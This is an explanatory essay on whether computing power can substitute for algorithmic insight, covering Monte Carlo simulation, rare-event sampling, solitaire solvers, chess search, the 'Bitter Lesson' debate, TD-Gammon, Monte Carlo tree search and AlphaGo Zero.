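# Simulation by computing power versus algorithmic insight in solving hard AI problems

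## What does it mean to compute an answer instead of understanding the problem?

People can use a computer to solve a hard problem in two broad ways. One is to study the problem until they see how to get the answer directly, then write that method as a program. The other is to have the machine try possibilities, play the situation through many times, or imitate something that already solves the problem, until it finds an answer. The first way depends on algorithmic insight, meaning knowledge of a problem's structure that lets a method reach the answer with much less computation. The second depends mostly on computing power. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about how far computing power can replace insight. The best-known recent statement of this dispute is "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that general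 methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the long run. The choice between the two approaches is older than AI, and one of the clearest early cases involved a card game.

### Ulam's solitaire and the Monte Carlo method

In 1946 Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was playing solitaire while recovering from an illness. He wanted to know the chance of winning a game of Canfield, laid out with 52 cards. In a recollection printed in Eckhardt (1987), Ulam says he spent a lot of time on "pure combinatorial calculations", then wondered whether it might be more practical to lay the cards out a hundred times and count the wins. He soon thought of physics problems that had the same form, and later that year he described the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann.

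Statisticians already knew about sampling, but von Neumann was attracted by the prospect of doing it on an electronic computer. In March 1947 he sent Los Alamos a plan for following neutrons through a fission weapon. The program starts a neutron at some position and speed, then uses a random number to set how far it flies before hitting a nucleus. Short flights are more likely than long ones, so the program draws a number x evenly between 0 and 1 and converts it into the distance −ln x (in units of the average flight). It uses another random number to choose whether the collision scatters the neutron, absorbs it or splits the nucleus, each with its measured probability. A split releases two, three or four new neutrons, which the program also follows. The last step is to count the neutrons. Eckhardt compares each neutron's history to a single game of solitaire. Von Neumann estimated that following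 100 neutrons through 100 collisions each would take the ENIAC, an early electronic computer, about five hours.

The method's founding paper is *The Monte Carlo Method* (Metropolis and Ulam, 1949). Metropolis and Ulam called the odds of winning at solitaire "a completely intractable task" to calculate, even for games in which skill plays no part, and recommended playing out many games and measuring the proportion won. They also considered the volume of an irregular region in a space of twenty dimensions. Cutting each axis into ten parts gives 10<sup>20</sup> grid points, far too many to check. Picking 10,000 points at random and counting how many fall inside the region should give the volume to within a few per cent, provided that the region is not a vanishingly small part of the whole. They noted that such an estimate lies within given limits "with great probability", but never with certainty.

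### One probability, worked out both ways

Take a question that has a simple formula: how likely is it that, among 23 people, at least two share a birthday? The trick is to compute the chance that nobody does. The second person misses the first person's birthday with probability 364/365, the third misses both earlier ones with probability 363/365, and so on down to 343/365 for the last. If all 365 days are equally likely, the answer is

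1 − (364/365 × 363/365 × … × 343/365) = 0.507297…

That takes fewer than fifty arithmetic operations.

Someone who did not see the trick could still get the answer by drawing N groups of 23 random days and reporting the share of groups that contain a repeat. Each group counts as 1 if it has a repeat and 0 if it doesn't, so the variance of each result is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a repeat. Averaging N independent groups divides the variance by N, so the standard error, which is the typical size of the miss, is √(p(1 − p)/N). For the birthday question this is about 0.05 after 100 groups, 0.005 after 10,000 and 0.0005 after a million. Each further digit requires a hundred times as many groups, so bringing the standard error down to half a unit in the sixth decimal place would take about a trillion.

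Simulation looks much worse than the formula here, but it is more flexible. If the question changes to three people sharing a birthday, or to real birthdays that bunch in some months, the formula has to be rethought, while the simulation needs only a line or two changed. Biondini (2015), in *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*, also points out that the error shrinks as 1/√N whatever the number of dimensions, which is why 10,000 points could stand in for 10<sup>20</sup>. Metropolis and Ulam noticed that because the trials are independent, many computers can share them, whereas in the usual step-by-step solution of an equation each step has to wait for the one before.

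### Rare events

Simulation does much worse when the event of interest is rare. The error relative to the probability itself then matters, and Biondini gives it as √((1 − Q)/(NQ)) for an event of probability Q. When Q is small, this is close to 1/√(NQ), where NQ is the expected number of occurrences in N trials. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 occurrences, which means about 100 million trials for a one-in-a-million event and 100 billion for a one-in-a-billion event.

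Smaller experiments can mislead. In the lecture slides *Rare event simulation*, Bruno Tuffin notes that an event with a probability of one in a billion takes about a billion runs on average to appear once, and that most experiments will return an estimate of zero with a confidence interval of zero width. A careless reader could mistake that result for proof that the event cannot happen.

Biondini works through a case equivalent to asking how often 100 tosses of a fair coin give at least 85 heads. A short sum of binomial coefficients gives 2.4 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. In his simulation of 100,000 sequences, none had more than 75 heads. The remedy is importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. If the coin instead comes up heads 70% of the time, at least 85 heads should appear in about four of every 10,000 sequences. The program gives each of these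 sequences a weight of less than one billionth, because the biased coin made it more than a billion times as likely. The weighted average then estimates the probability for the fair coin.

However, somebody had to know which way to bias the coin. The choice is obvious here, but in a nuclear plant or a telephone network it may require understanding how the system fails, and Biondini warns that a bad choice can make the estimate worse than plain sampling. He also shows that a perfect choice exists, under which every sample returns the exact answer, but constructing it requires already knowing the probability being estimated. So the more one knows about the problem, the fewer trials one needs. Eckhardt makes a similar remark about neutron simulations, where the techniques for reducing the error "frequently reflect the addition of known physics to the problem". For example, when only one neutron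 in many thousands gets through a shield, the program can add up the small chance of escape at every collision instead of counting only the neutrons that get through.

### Ulam's question, and some terms

Ulam's solitaire question now has something close to an answer. In *The Winnability of Klondike Solitaire and Many Other Patience Games* (2019; journal version February 2026), Blake and Gent estimate that 71.245% of Canfield deals are winnable (±0.031 percentage points), as are 81.945% of deals in Klondike, the game in Windows Solitaire (±0.084). Either figure could answer Ulam's question, since some players call Klondike "Canfield" and nobody knows which game he meant. Both figures assume a player who knows where every card is, so they are upper limits on how often Ulam could have won. The study's experiments took about 30 years of processor time in total.

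Three terms help describe their program, Solvitaire. *Simulation* means running a step-by-step model of a task, a physical process or a mind to see what happens. A *rollout* is one simulated or real attempt at a task, from start to outcome, such as one hand of solitaire played to the end. *Search* means generating candidate answers or actions and keeping those that score best. Solvitaire deals cards at random, as Ulam proposed, but it searches within each deal by trying a legal move, then another from the new position, and backing up whenever it gets stuck. If it runs out of alternatives without a win, it has proved that the deal cannot be won.

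A *verifier* is a procedure that checks or scores a proposed answer. In solitaire, anyone can check a solution by replaying the moves to see whether they win. Programmers use test suites for the same purpose, and mathematicians can use Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Search works best where checking is fast and reliable, because even wild guesses can then be tested and discarded if they are wrong.

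*Learning* means using computation to adjust a model from examples or experience so that later tasks need less work. Solvitaire does not learn, so a new deal takes as much computation after a million deals as at the start. But its developers did use *amortisation*, which means doing computation once, in training or preparation, so that each later use needs little. Any deal that is unwinnable when the player draws five cards at a time is also unwinnable when drawing ten, so they did not have to test it again. Such reuse let them determine the results of a million deals in one variant of Klondike while running Solvitaire on only 5,997 of them. Computation in AI is usually counted in *FLOPs*, or floating-point arithmetic operations, and the birthday formula takes fewer than fifty.

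Solvitaire also uses a good deal of insight into the game. For example, some moves are always safe. If the piles the player is building up have reached the eight of clubs, the eight of spades, the seven of diamonds and the nine of hearts, the ten of hearts can go up at once, because the only cards it could usefully hold on the table can go up as well. Blake and Gent proved two such shortcuts correct. On 10,000 test deals of Klondike, with an hour allowed for each, the program left 481 unresolved without the shortcuts and 38 with them. Such insight can also be wrong. An early version of Solvitaire and an older Klondike solver shared a plausible shortcut that turned out to be false. Blake and Gent believe that this or some other bug caused the older program to wrongly declare six of its first 50,000 deals unwinnable.

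The chance of winning Clock Patience can be found by reasoning alone. The player makes no choices, because each card turned up determines which pile to turn from next, and play stops at the fourth king. The player wins only if that king is the last of the 52 cards. Every card is equally likely to come last and four of them are kings, so the chance of winning is exactly 1/13. Perpetual Motion also involves no choices, but the best figure that Blake and Gent cite for the chance of winning it, 8.6692%, comes from sampling.

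### What a simulation can be a simulation of

People who propose to solve a hard problem by simulation may mean quite different things. They may want to simulate the task itself, as Ulam did with hands of solitaire. This requires the rules of the task and a way to tell success from failure. Solitaire is unusual in having both completely specified, whereas a sales negotiation, for example, has no rule book.

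Researchers may instead want to simulate the physical process behind a question. Von Neumann worked from measured probabilities of what happens when neutrons meet nuclei, and he simplified the rest. His first scheme assumed a perfectly spherical arrangement and treated the material as stationary, although it moves in a real explosion. Unlike a simulated card game, whose rules are known, a simulation like this may rest on a false model of the world, in which case more trials will only make the wrong answer more precise.

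The most ambitious proposal is to simulate a human brain, or the evolutionary process that produced brains, and let the resulting mind understand and solve the problem. In principle, no person would need to understand it. Researchers would instead need to understand neurons or the conditions under which intelligence evolved, and they might need an enormous amount of computation.

### What would count as a substitute

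Every simulator and search program contains some insight, so computation never replaces insight entirely. A more useful test is whether it can deliver the same result with a feasible amount of computing when nobody has found the direct method. Because sampling never offers certainty, "the same result" means one that is accurate enough for the purpose. Without the limit on computing, universal search, which works through all possible programs, would count as a substitute for almost any discovery. Computation passes this test on Klondike, whose odds are now known to within about a tenth of a percentage point, although there is still no formula for them and the shortcuts in Solvitaire fall far short of one. Plain sampling fails the test when the task is to estimate the probability of 85 heads in 100 tosses.

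The same two approaches now compete in research on neural networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a research programme that aims to outperform random sampling at understanding what a network will output. Researchers usually find a network's average output by running it on many inputs and averaging the results. The centre, which works on the theory of AI safety, wants to derive such quantities from the network's internal structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that part of the motive is to estimate how often rare catastrophic behaviour will occur without having to wait for it to show up in samples.

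The programme rests on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. According to the summary of a talk titled *Low probability estimation*, the principle is that whatever random sampling can estimate, a method that exploits the underlying structure should be able to estimate at least as well. The evidence so far is mixed. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the centre reports beating sampling on a simple type of network without running the network, but only for wide networks with random, untrained weights. Trained networks are harder. *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small models, includes a trained network with just 432 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The centre says it would regard merely matching sampling on this network as a major research breakthrough.

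## How did the dispute between computing power and insight develop in AI?

AI researchers first had this argument over chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950), a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, hoped that a chess program would lead to machines for harder tasks, such as translation and military planning. He explained why a machine could not play out every possible game. A player usually has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10<sup>120</sup>. A machine that checked a million games every second would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move.

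In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing matches from piles, and a simple rule shows who is winning. The pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and the ones in each column are counted. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. With piles of one, two and three matches (01, 10 and 11), both columns contain two ones, so the player about to move is losing. A machine using this rule plays perfectly with almost no computation. Shannon doubted that anyone would ever find such a rule for chess.

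### Shannon's two types of program

Shannon instead proposed looking a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a rough formula. A queen counts for 9 points, a rook for 5, a bishop or knight for 3 and a pawn for 1, with small adjustments for weak pawns and the number of available moves. The program assumes that each side will choose its best move, and works backwards from the scores to pick its own.

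Shannon described two ways for a chess program to decide which lines to examine. A type A program examines every line to a fixed depth. Three moves by each side give about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes at a million positions per second. The program would also play badly, because it stops at the fixed depth even in the middle of an exchange, and may count a queen as won when the opponent is about to take one back. A type B program follows checks, captures and other forcing moves until the position settles down, and ignores moves that look pointless. This is closer to how people play. Shannon cited an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master considered 44 positions before choosing a move.

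Shannon preferred type B, but worried that even this relied too much on "brute force". He still did not want programmers to copy human players. Computers are fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns, so he thought they should calculate more than people do, with some selection to keep the calculation manageable.

Early results favoured selective search. Course notes from UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) describe a type A program at Los Alamos that took 12 minutes to look two moves ahead for each side on a reduced board of 36 squares, and could beat only weak players. A type B program on a faster IBM machine looked equally far ahead on the full board in eight minutes and played like a passable amateur. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B remained more popular until the 1970s.

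### Heuristics and the combinatorial explosion

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, made selective search into a general theory. According to a history of early AI by the Computer History Museum, they believed that search guided by heuristics, or rules of thumb that usually work, could solve all AI problems. They built their Logic Theorist and General Problem Solver programs on this idea.

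The museum also counts alpha-beta pruning as a heuristic, although it is safer than a rule of thumb because it never makes the program's final choice worse. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level and is considering a second. If the first reply it examines wins the program's queen for nothing, it can reject the second move without checking other replies, because that move is already known to be worse than the first. The museum estimates that this can reduce the effective number of options at each turn from 38 to six, and sometimes to three. With six options, looking six turns ahead means examining about 47,000 lines of play instead of three billion. Later "brute force" programs therefore owed much of their search depth to an algorithmic insight.

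Critics doubted that such tricks would be enough. Britain's Science Research Council asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill, an outsider to AI, to review the field. Lighthill (1973), in the *Lighthill Report*, blamed many of its disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion", the very fast growth in the number of ways to combine facts or moves as a problem gets larger. In theorem proving, he wrote, this was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". He thought that programs succeeded only when people had put a lot of subject knowledge into them. The best chess programs played like experienced club amateurs, and he credited most of their strength to the human skill in their scoring formulas. British funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

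John McCarthy, a founder of the field, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that researchers had always known about the combinatorial explosion and used heuristics to reduce it. He also disagreed about what made chess programs play well, since experiments had shown that choosing which lines to examine mattered more than scoring the final positions. But he did not expect better search alone to produce master-level chess. He thought programs would also need to recognise the patterns that players call chess ideas, and to break a position into parts.

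Lighthill's point about computing power is easy to check with Shannon's numbers. A computer a thousand times faster lets a plain type A program look only one more move ahead for each side. A program that prunes to six options per turn gains nearly two. Whether that is enough depends on how much an extra move improves play, and in chess it turned out to help a lot.

### Moravec against McCarthy

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher then at Stanford, made the most forceful early case for computing power in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976). He argued that AI was making slow progress because its computers were about a million times too weak. He first pointed out that intelligence had evolved separately in vertebrates and in molluscs such as the octopus, so he thought it might be less difficult to build than people assumed.

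Moravec then compared a computer with human vision. He assumed that the visual system puts each image through about a thousand layers of simple processing, ten times a second. That makes 10,000 operations per second, each on an image of a million dots. The PDP-10, a standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to do one of these operations, so it was 1.6 million times too slow to match human vision. A separate estimate, based on 40 billion neurons that can each switch on or off every millisecond, also found the computer too slow by a factor of about a million. Both estimates relied on guesses about what neurons do, and Moravec admitted that the data were scanty.

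He compared the situation to early aviation. Flying is very hard with a weak engine, whereas "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can refine the wings after some experience in the air. He also claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and were impractical only because computers lacked the power to run them.

McCarthy answered within three weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, and he called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false". His best argument was that if Moravec knew a brute-force solution to vision, he could have shown it working slowly on a single picture. By Moravec's own numbers, this would have taken a thousand operations at 160 seconds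 each, or about 44 hours, and he had already used several times that much computer time.

This is a good objection to the claim that the solutions were already known. It is weaker against another of Moravec's arguments, that faster computers would let researchers find solutions by trying out competing schemes. Nobody can try many schemes at 44 hours a picture. The learning systems that later came to dominate computer vision also needed enormous numbers of examples. At that speed, a PDP-10 would have taken about 5,000 years to process a million pictures once.

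McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase in computing power, but he never accepted that power was the main thing missing. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". If a program needed far more computation than a person to do equally well, he took this as proof that its designers did not understand the task. Both men could have been right, because McCarthy was talking about what an ideal programmer could do with a small computer, and Moravec about the quickest route for real programmers.

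Moravec's timing was much too optimistic. He expected a million dollars to buy the equivalent of a human brain in about ten years. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he instead predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. By 1998 he had also raised his estimate of the required computing power to 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), according to Samuel Albanie's *Reflections on 2025*, excerpted in *The compute theory of everything* (2026). That is about a hundred times the figure implied by his 1976 essay.

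### From Belle to Deep Blue

Moravec's side won its first famous victory in chess. In 1977 Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories built Belle, a computer designed only for chess. By 1980 it had special circuits for generating moves and scoring positions, and could examine 160,000 positions per second. According to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, in 1982 this $17,000 machine beat Cray Blitz, a program running on a $10 million supercomputer. Chess programs with extensive human knowledge built in also began to lose to faster ones. Their rules of thumb sometimes rejected a brilliant move because it looked bad, while a program that examined every move would find it.

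In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, while examining up to about 200 million positions per second on custom chips. That was 1,250 times Belle's speed, enough to look about two more moves ahead for each side by the rough calculation above. McCarthy was unimpressed, and compared competitive computer chess to genetics in which researchers bred fruit flies for racing instead of studying inheritance.

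Deep Blue combined fast type A search with expert chess knowledge. The writer Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as a non-expert outsider to the field, drew on an overview of the machine by three of its developers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu. He reports that Deep Blue scored positions using roughly 8,000 features, many of them based on expert knowledge and on analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. One feature concerned rooks, which are most useful on a file with no pawns in the way. If a pawn blocked the rook's file but was in a position to capture an enemy pawn, and so might leave the file, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the credit for an open file. Its developers considered this feature critical in the second game against Kasparov.

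Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid of search and expert knowledge. The Computer History Museum credits its victory mainly to speed, since its software techniques were mostly 20 years old. Both descriptions fit the machine, and measuring how much each factor contributed would require a match against an equally fast Deep Blue without the chess knowledge. Two decades later, the program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength without hand-made features like Deep Blue's, starting with only the rules and learning by playing itself.

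### The argument of "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton (2019) turned this history into a general argument in *The Bitter Lesson*. He observes that the cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, yet researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed. If it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve performance. But much more computation becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project.

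Sutton then makes four historical observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

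Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" takes its examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract in the 1970s, and deep learning later did better with even less human knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks have replaced the programs that researchers once wrote to look for edges and simple shapes.

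Sutton singles out search and learning because both seem able to use any amount of computation. A faster computer can examine more candidates or learn from more examples, but if it runs a fixed set of hand-written rules, it only gives the same answers sooner. He therefore wants researchers to build in only general methods of discovery and leave out what people have already discovered.

How long a hand-built advantage lasts depends on how much computation it saves and whether that saving grows with the demands of the task. Suppose human knowledge lets a program do a task with a thousandth of the computation. If computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, the rate Moravec reported in 1976, a general method can match the program at its original cost after 15 years. But some insights save more as the demands grow. In the birthday problem, each extra digit of accuracy adds almost no computation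 to the formula but makes sampling take a hundred times more, which at the same rate means waiting another ten years for every digit. Sutton's argument works well for fixed savings but gives little reason to expect computation to overtake insights whose savings keep growing.

Falling prices also explain only part of the growth in computing. In *Does it appear "building in how we think" works*, a chapter of Stanford's 2021 AI100 report, a panel of AI researchers cited OpenAI's finding that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. That is roughly elevenfold growth a year, compared with a factor of 1.4 a year from the traditional doubling of processing power every two years. Developers were evidently getting most of the increase by using more hardware for longer, which costs more money. The panel thought such growth could not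 last.

### Were the examples selected?

Sutton chose cases in which computation won. Nielsen points out that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators. He also says that human understanding has contributed far more than faster computers to factoring, the problem of finding which primes multiply to give a large number. Nielsen thinks that dismissing these examples as not being AI problems comes close to defining AI as whatever people have failed to solve by understanding it, which would make the bitter lesson true almost by definition.

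AI's history is also less one-sided than Sutton's examples suggest. The AI100 panel recalls that in the 1980s the general-purpose methods of Newell and Simon lost to expert systems, which were programs full of hand-written specialist rules. General methods came out ahead again only in the 2010s. Sutton can explain this because he accepts that knowledge helps in the short term, but his claim is then hard to test unless he says how long the short term is. Nielsen makes the same complaint about the word "ultimately", which could mean five years or a hundred. He guesses, without evidence, that Deep Blue would have easily beaten anything built on AlphaZero's approach in 1997. A team that wanted to beat Kasparov that year was right to put in chess knowledge.

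Another counterexample comes from physics. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that ordinary deep learning is almost hopeless on some problems in lattice field theory, a way of calculating how particles behave on a grid of points. Deep learning works on them when researchers build in the symmetries of the physics. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. That would explain why the lesson fits speech and vision so well. People recognise faces easily but cannot write down how they do it, so programmers had only poor rules to build in.

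### Do convolution and the transformer count as insight?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in "A Better Lesson" (2019). As AI100 quotes him, AI's successes "have all required substantial amounts of human ingenuity". Convolution, the technique behind many image-recognition networks, is a good test of that claim. A convolutional network slides the same small pattern detector across the whole image, so it does not have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each part of the image. A simple detector covering three by three pixels has nine adjustable numbers, whereas connecting every pixel of a million-pixel image to every pixel of an equally large output would take a trillion.

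This saving comes from knowing that an object in a picture remains the same object when it moves, which is algorithmic insight in the ordinary sense. Sutton himself mentions convolution as one of the few notions that modern vision systems still use. Yet later in the essay he lists space and symmetries among the things that researchers should not build in, and convolution builds in a symmetry of space. His example therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that vision systems improved when researchers replaced many detailed assumptions with a few broad ones.

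The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is harder to classify. It lets each word in a passage draw information from the others, and learns from examples which ones matter. The AI100 panel treats it as the right architecture for language, as convolution is for vision. But it contains no grammar or dictionary, and developers now use it for images too. It looks more like an insight into how to organise learning on a computer than an insight into language, and Sutton explicitly wants researchers to keep working on general methods of that kind. Brooks is right that the successes took ingenuity, but Sutton can accept that as long as the ingenuity goes into the learning method.

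### The argument in 2025 and 2026

In 2021 the AI100 panel suggested that the dominance of deep learning might be coming to an end, but this has not happened. Albanie recounts that he had spent months at Oxford designing specialised networks for vision when, in early 2021, a simple system trained with far more computation beat them. He now holds what he jokingly calls the "Compute Theory of Everything", which he traces back to Moravec. The blogger who posted an excerpt from his account objects that computation is necessary but not sufficient, because language models are a limited design.

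Sutton has objected that language models rely on human knowledge, since they learn by imitating what people have written, although many people see them as proof of his bitter lesson. His objection is consistent with the 2019 essay, where he asked for systems that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". The knowledge now enters through the training data instead of hand-written rules. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argued that AI systems should learn mainly from their own interactions with the world. Language models may turn out to support the bitter lesson or to be the next method it predicts will be surpassed, depending on whether learning from experience can overtake them.

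Others doubt that the current approach will be enough, even with more computation. The news site Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says the field is now returning to research, "just with big computers". Sutskever is unlikely to underestimate scale, since he helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that did much to convince researchers of its value.

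Yann LeCun, who had said that scaling language models would not produce human-level AI, left Meta in 2025 and launched a company called AMI Labs. He wants systems to learn a world model, an internal model of how actions lead to consequences. His design, JEPA, compresses what it observes into an abstract summary that leaves out unnecessary detail, then makes predictions within that summary instead of predicting every word or pixel. A robot using a version built at Meta learned to move objects it had not seen before. Systems that could try out actions internally might need far less trial and error in the real world, but for now this works only on fairly short, specific tasks.

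Transformer concedes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The sceptics' best evidence is how much experience machines need. The article's author qualified for a driving test in Florida after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The comparison favours the human, who had already spent years learning to see and move, with a brain shaped by evolution. The gap is still enormous, and LeCun is betting that a better design can close much of it.

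## How does simulated play turn computation into skill?

A machine can need far more practice than a person and still become the stronger player if it can practice quickly enough. This is possible in board games because a computer can play both sides and finish a game in seconds. Researchers use the term *self-play* for training a system on games it plays against copies of itself. Self-play had its first big success in backgammon.

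### TD-Gammon

The deep searches that worked in chess are impractical in backgammon because the dice add so many possibilities. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, counts 21 possible rolls per turn and about 20 legal moves for each. One turn by each side therefore gives about 176,000 possibilities, compared with Shannon's estimate of 1,000 in chess. A backgammon program has to judge positions well without looking far ahead, but programmers had found it very hard to write down how experts do this, and the experts kept changing their minds.

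Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built a backgammon program called TD-Gammon that learned to evaluate positions on its own. Its neural network estimates the chances of each result from the number of pieces each side has on each point of the board. The program plays both sides, and on every turn it compares all the legal moves and plays the one with the best estimate. The network's adjustable numbers, or weights, start out random, so at first the program plays at random.

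After each turn, the program shifts its previous estimate towards the new one. If Y<sub>t</sub> is the estimate at turn t and w stands for the weights, the change is

w<sub>t+1</sub> − w<sub>t</sub> = α(Y<sub>t+1</sub> − Y<sub>t</sub>) × (∇Y<sub>t</sub> + λ∇Y<sub>t−1</sub> + λ²∇Y<sub>t−2</sub> + …)

Each ∇Y is the direction to move the weights to raise that estimate. Suppose White's estimated chance of winning goes from 0.60 to 0.70 in one turn. The first estimate was probably too low, so the program raises it a little, and α sets how much. The factor λ gives earlier estimates a share of the correction. If λ is 0.7, the estimate from three turns earlier gets 0.7³, or about a third, as much. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the new estimate. The result is the only feedback the program gets from outside, and over many games its influence spreads back from the final positions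 to the opening.

Tesauro was surprised by how well this worked. Random players took hundreds or thousands of turns to finish a game that people finish in 50 or 60. But within a few thousand games the network had learned elementary tactics, and after 200,000 it played about as well as Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used hand-made measures of things like blockade strength.

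Self-play had therefore replaced both the expert games and the hand-made measures, but only up to a strong intermediate level. To go further, Tesauro put the measures back in. A later version combined them with much more training and a short search, and lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games.

The learning formula may have mattered less than the self-play. Pollack and Blair produced a competitive player without the formula in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*. They started with a network whose weights were all zero, made random changes and kept the ones that did well in play.

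### Monte Carlo tree search

TD-Gammon used most of its computation to learn, while Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom named in 2006, uses all of its computation to choose the next move. In its basic form, Monte Carlo tree search needs only the rules of the game.

The simplest way to choose a move by simulation is to play many random games after each legal move and pick the move that wins most often. This is Ulam's solitaire idea with an opponent added. But a random opponent will usually miss the one reply that refutes a bad move. Monte Carlo tree search deals with this by keeping a tree of the moves it has tried and their results. It repeats four steps:

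1. **Select.** Start at the current position and follow the tree downwards, choosing moves that have done well or that have had few tries.
2. **Expand.** On reaching the edge of the tree, add a new position to it.
3. **Roll out.** Play from there to the end of the game with random moves.
4. **Back up.** Record the result at every position along the path, as a win for one player and a loss for the other.

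When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. During selection, the program looks for good moves for both players, so a strong reply by the opponent gets more and more visits, which lowers the average result of the move that allowed it.

Selection has to balance moves that look good against moves that the program knows little about. The standard rule is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006. It picks the move j with the highest value of

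mean result of j + C × √(ln n / n<sub>j</sub>)

Here n is the number of visits to the current position, n<sub>j</sub> is the number of those visits that continued with move j, and C sets how much the program explores. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, C is 1, and the position has had 100 visits. Move A has averaged 0.60 over 70 visits, so its score is 0.60 + √(4.61/70) = 0.86. Move B has averaged 0.50 over 30 visits, so its score is 0.50 + √(4.61/30) = 0.89. The program tries B next, even though A has done better so far, because it has less evidence about B.

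If B continues to average 0.50, it gets seven visits in a row before A's score is higher again. B's share of the visits shrinks as the search goes on. If both averages held steady for a million visits, about 1,300 of them would go to B.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, with enough visits, the search settles on the best move against perfect play, but the number of visits needed can be very large. If a move looks strong but loses to one long and exact sequence of replies, the program may not visit that sequence often enough to detect the loss.

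The method did well at Go, in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. Nobody had found a good formula for scoring Go positions, and random rollouts don't need one. By 2008 a program had reached master level on a small 9×9 board, but on the full 19×19 board programs were still at amateur level in 2012.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, combined tree search with learning in AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. DeepMind first trained the move network to predict human experts' moves.

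In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues then stopped using human games for training. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, guides its tree search with a single network that gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. The exploration bonus for a move is proportional to its probability divided by one plus its number of visits, so the search rarely explores moves with a low probability. The program also replaces random rollouts with the network's estimate of who will win from each new position.

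To train the network, the program plays itself and runs 1,600 simulations before every move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The share of visits that each move receives is usually a better guide than the network's first guess, because the search has looked at what happens next. The program picks its move according to these shares, plays on to the end and notes the winner. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

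(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the network's prediction v of the actual result z. The second gets smaller as the network's move probabilities p approach the search's shares π. The last penalizes large weights θ.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5%, but the search rates the resulting positions highly and uses 40% of its visits on that move. Training moves the network's probability from 5% towards 40%. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts with a better guess and can use more of its visits on later moves. This improves the search's results, which become the network's next training target.

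The first version played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours, it overtook the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. It then beat that program 100–0, using four of Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs) while its opponent used 48. A larger version played 29 million games over 40 days and won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, a program with a similar design but which used human data. According to DeepMind (2017), AlphaGo Master had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie.

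After all this training, AlphaGo Zero still depended heavily on search. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The network alone was slightly weaker than the first version of AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion.

Better design also let AlphaGo Zero learn more from the same games. Silver and colleagues compared the old architecture with the new one by training four networks on the same set of games. A newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

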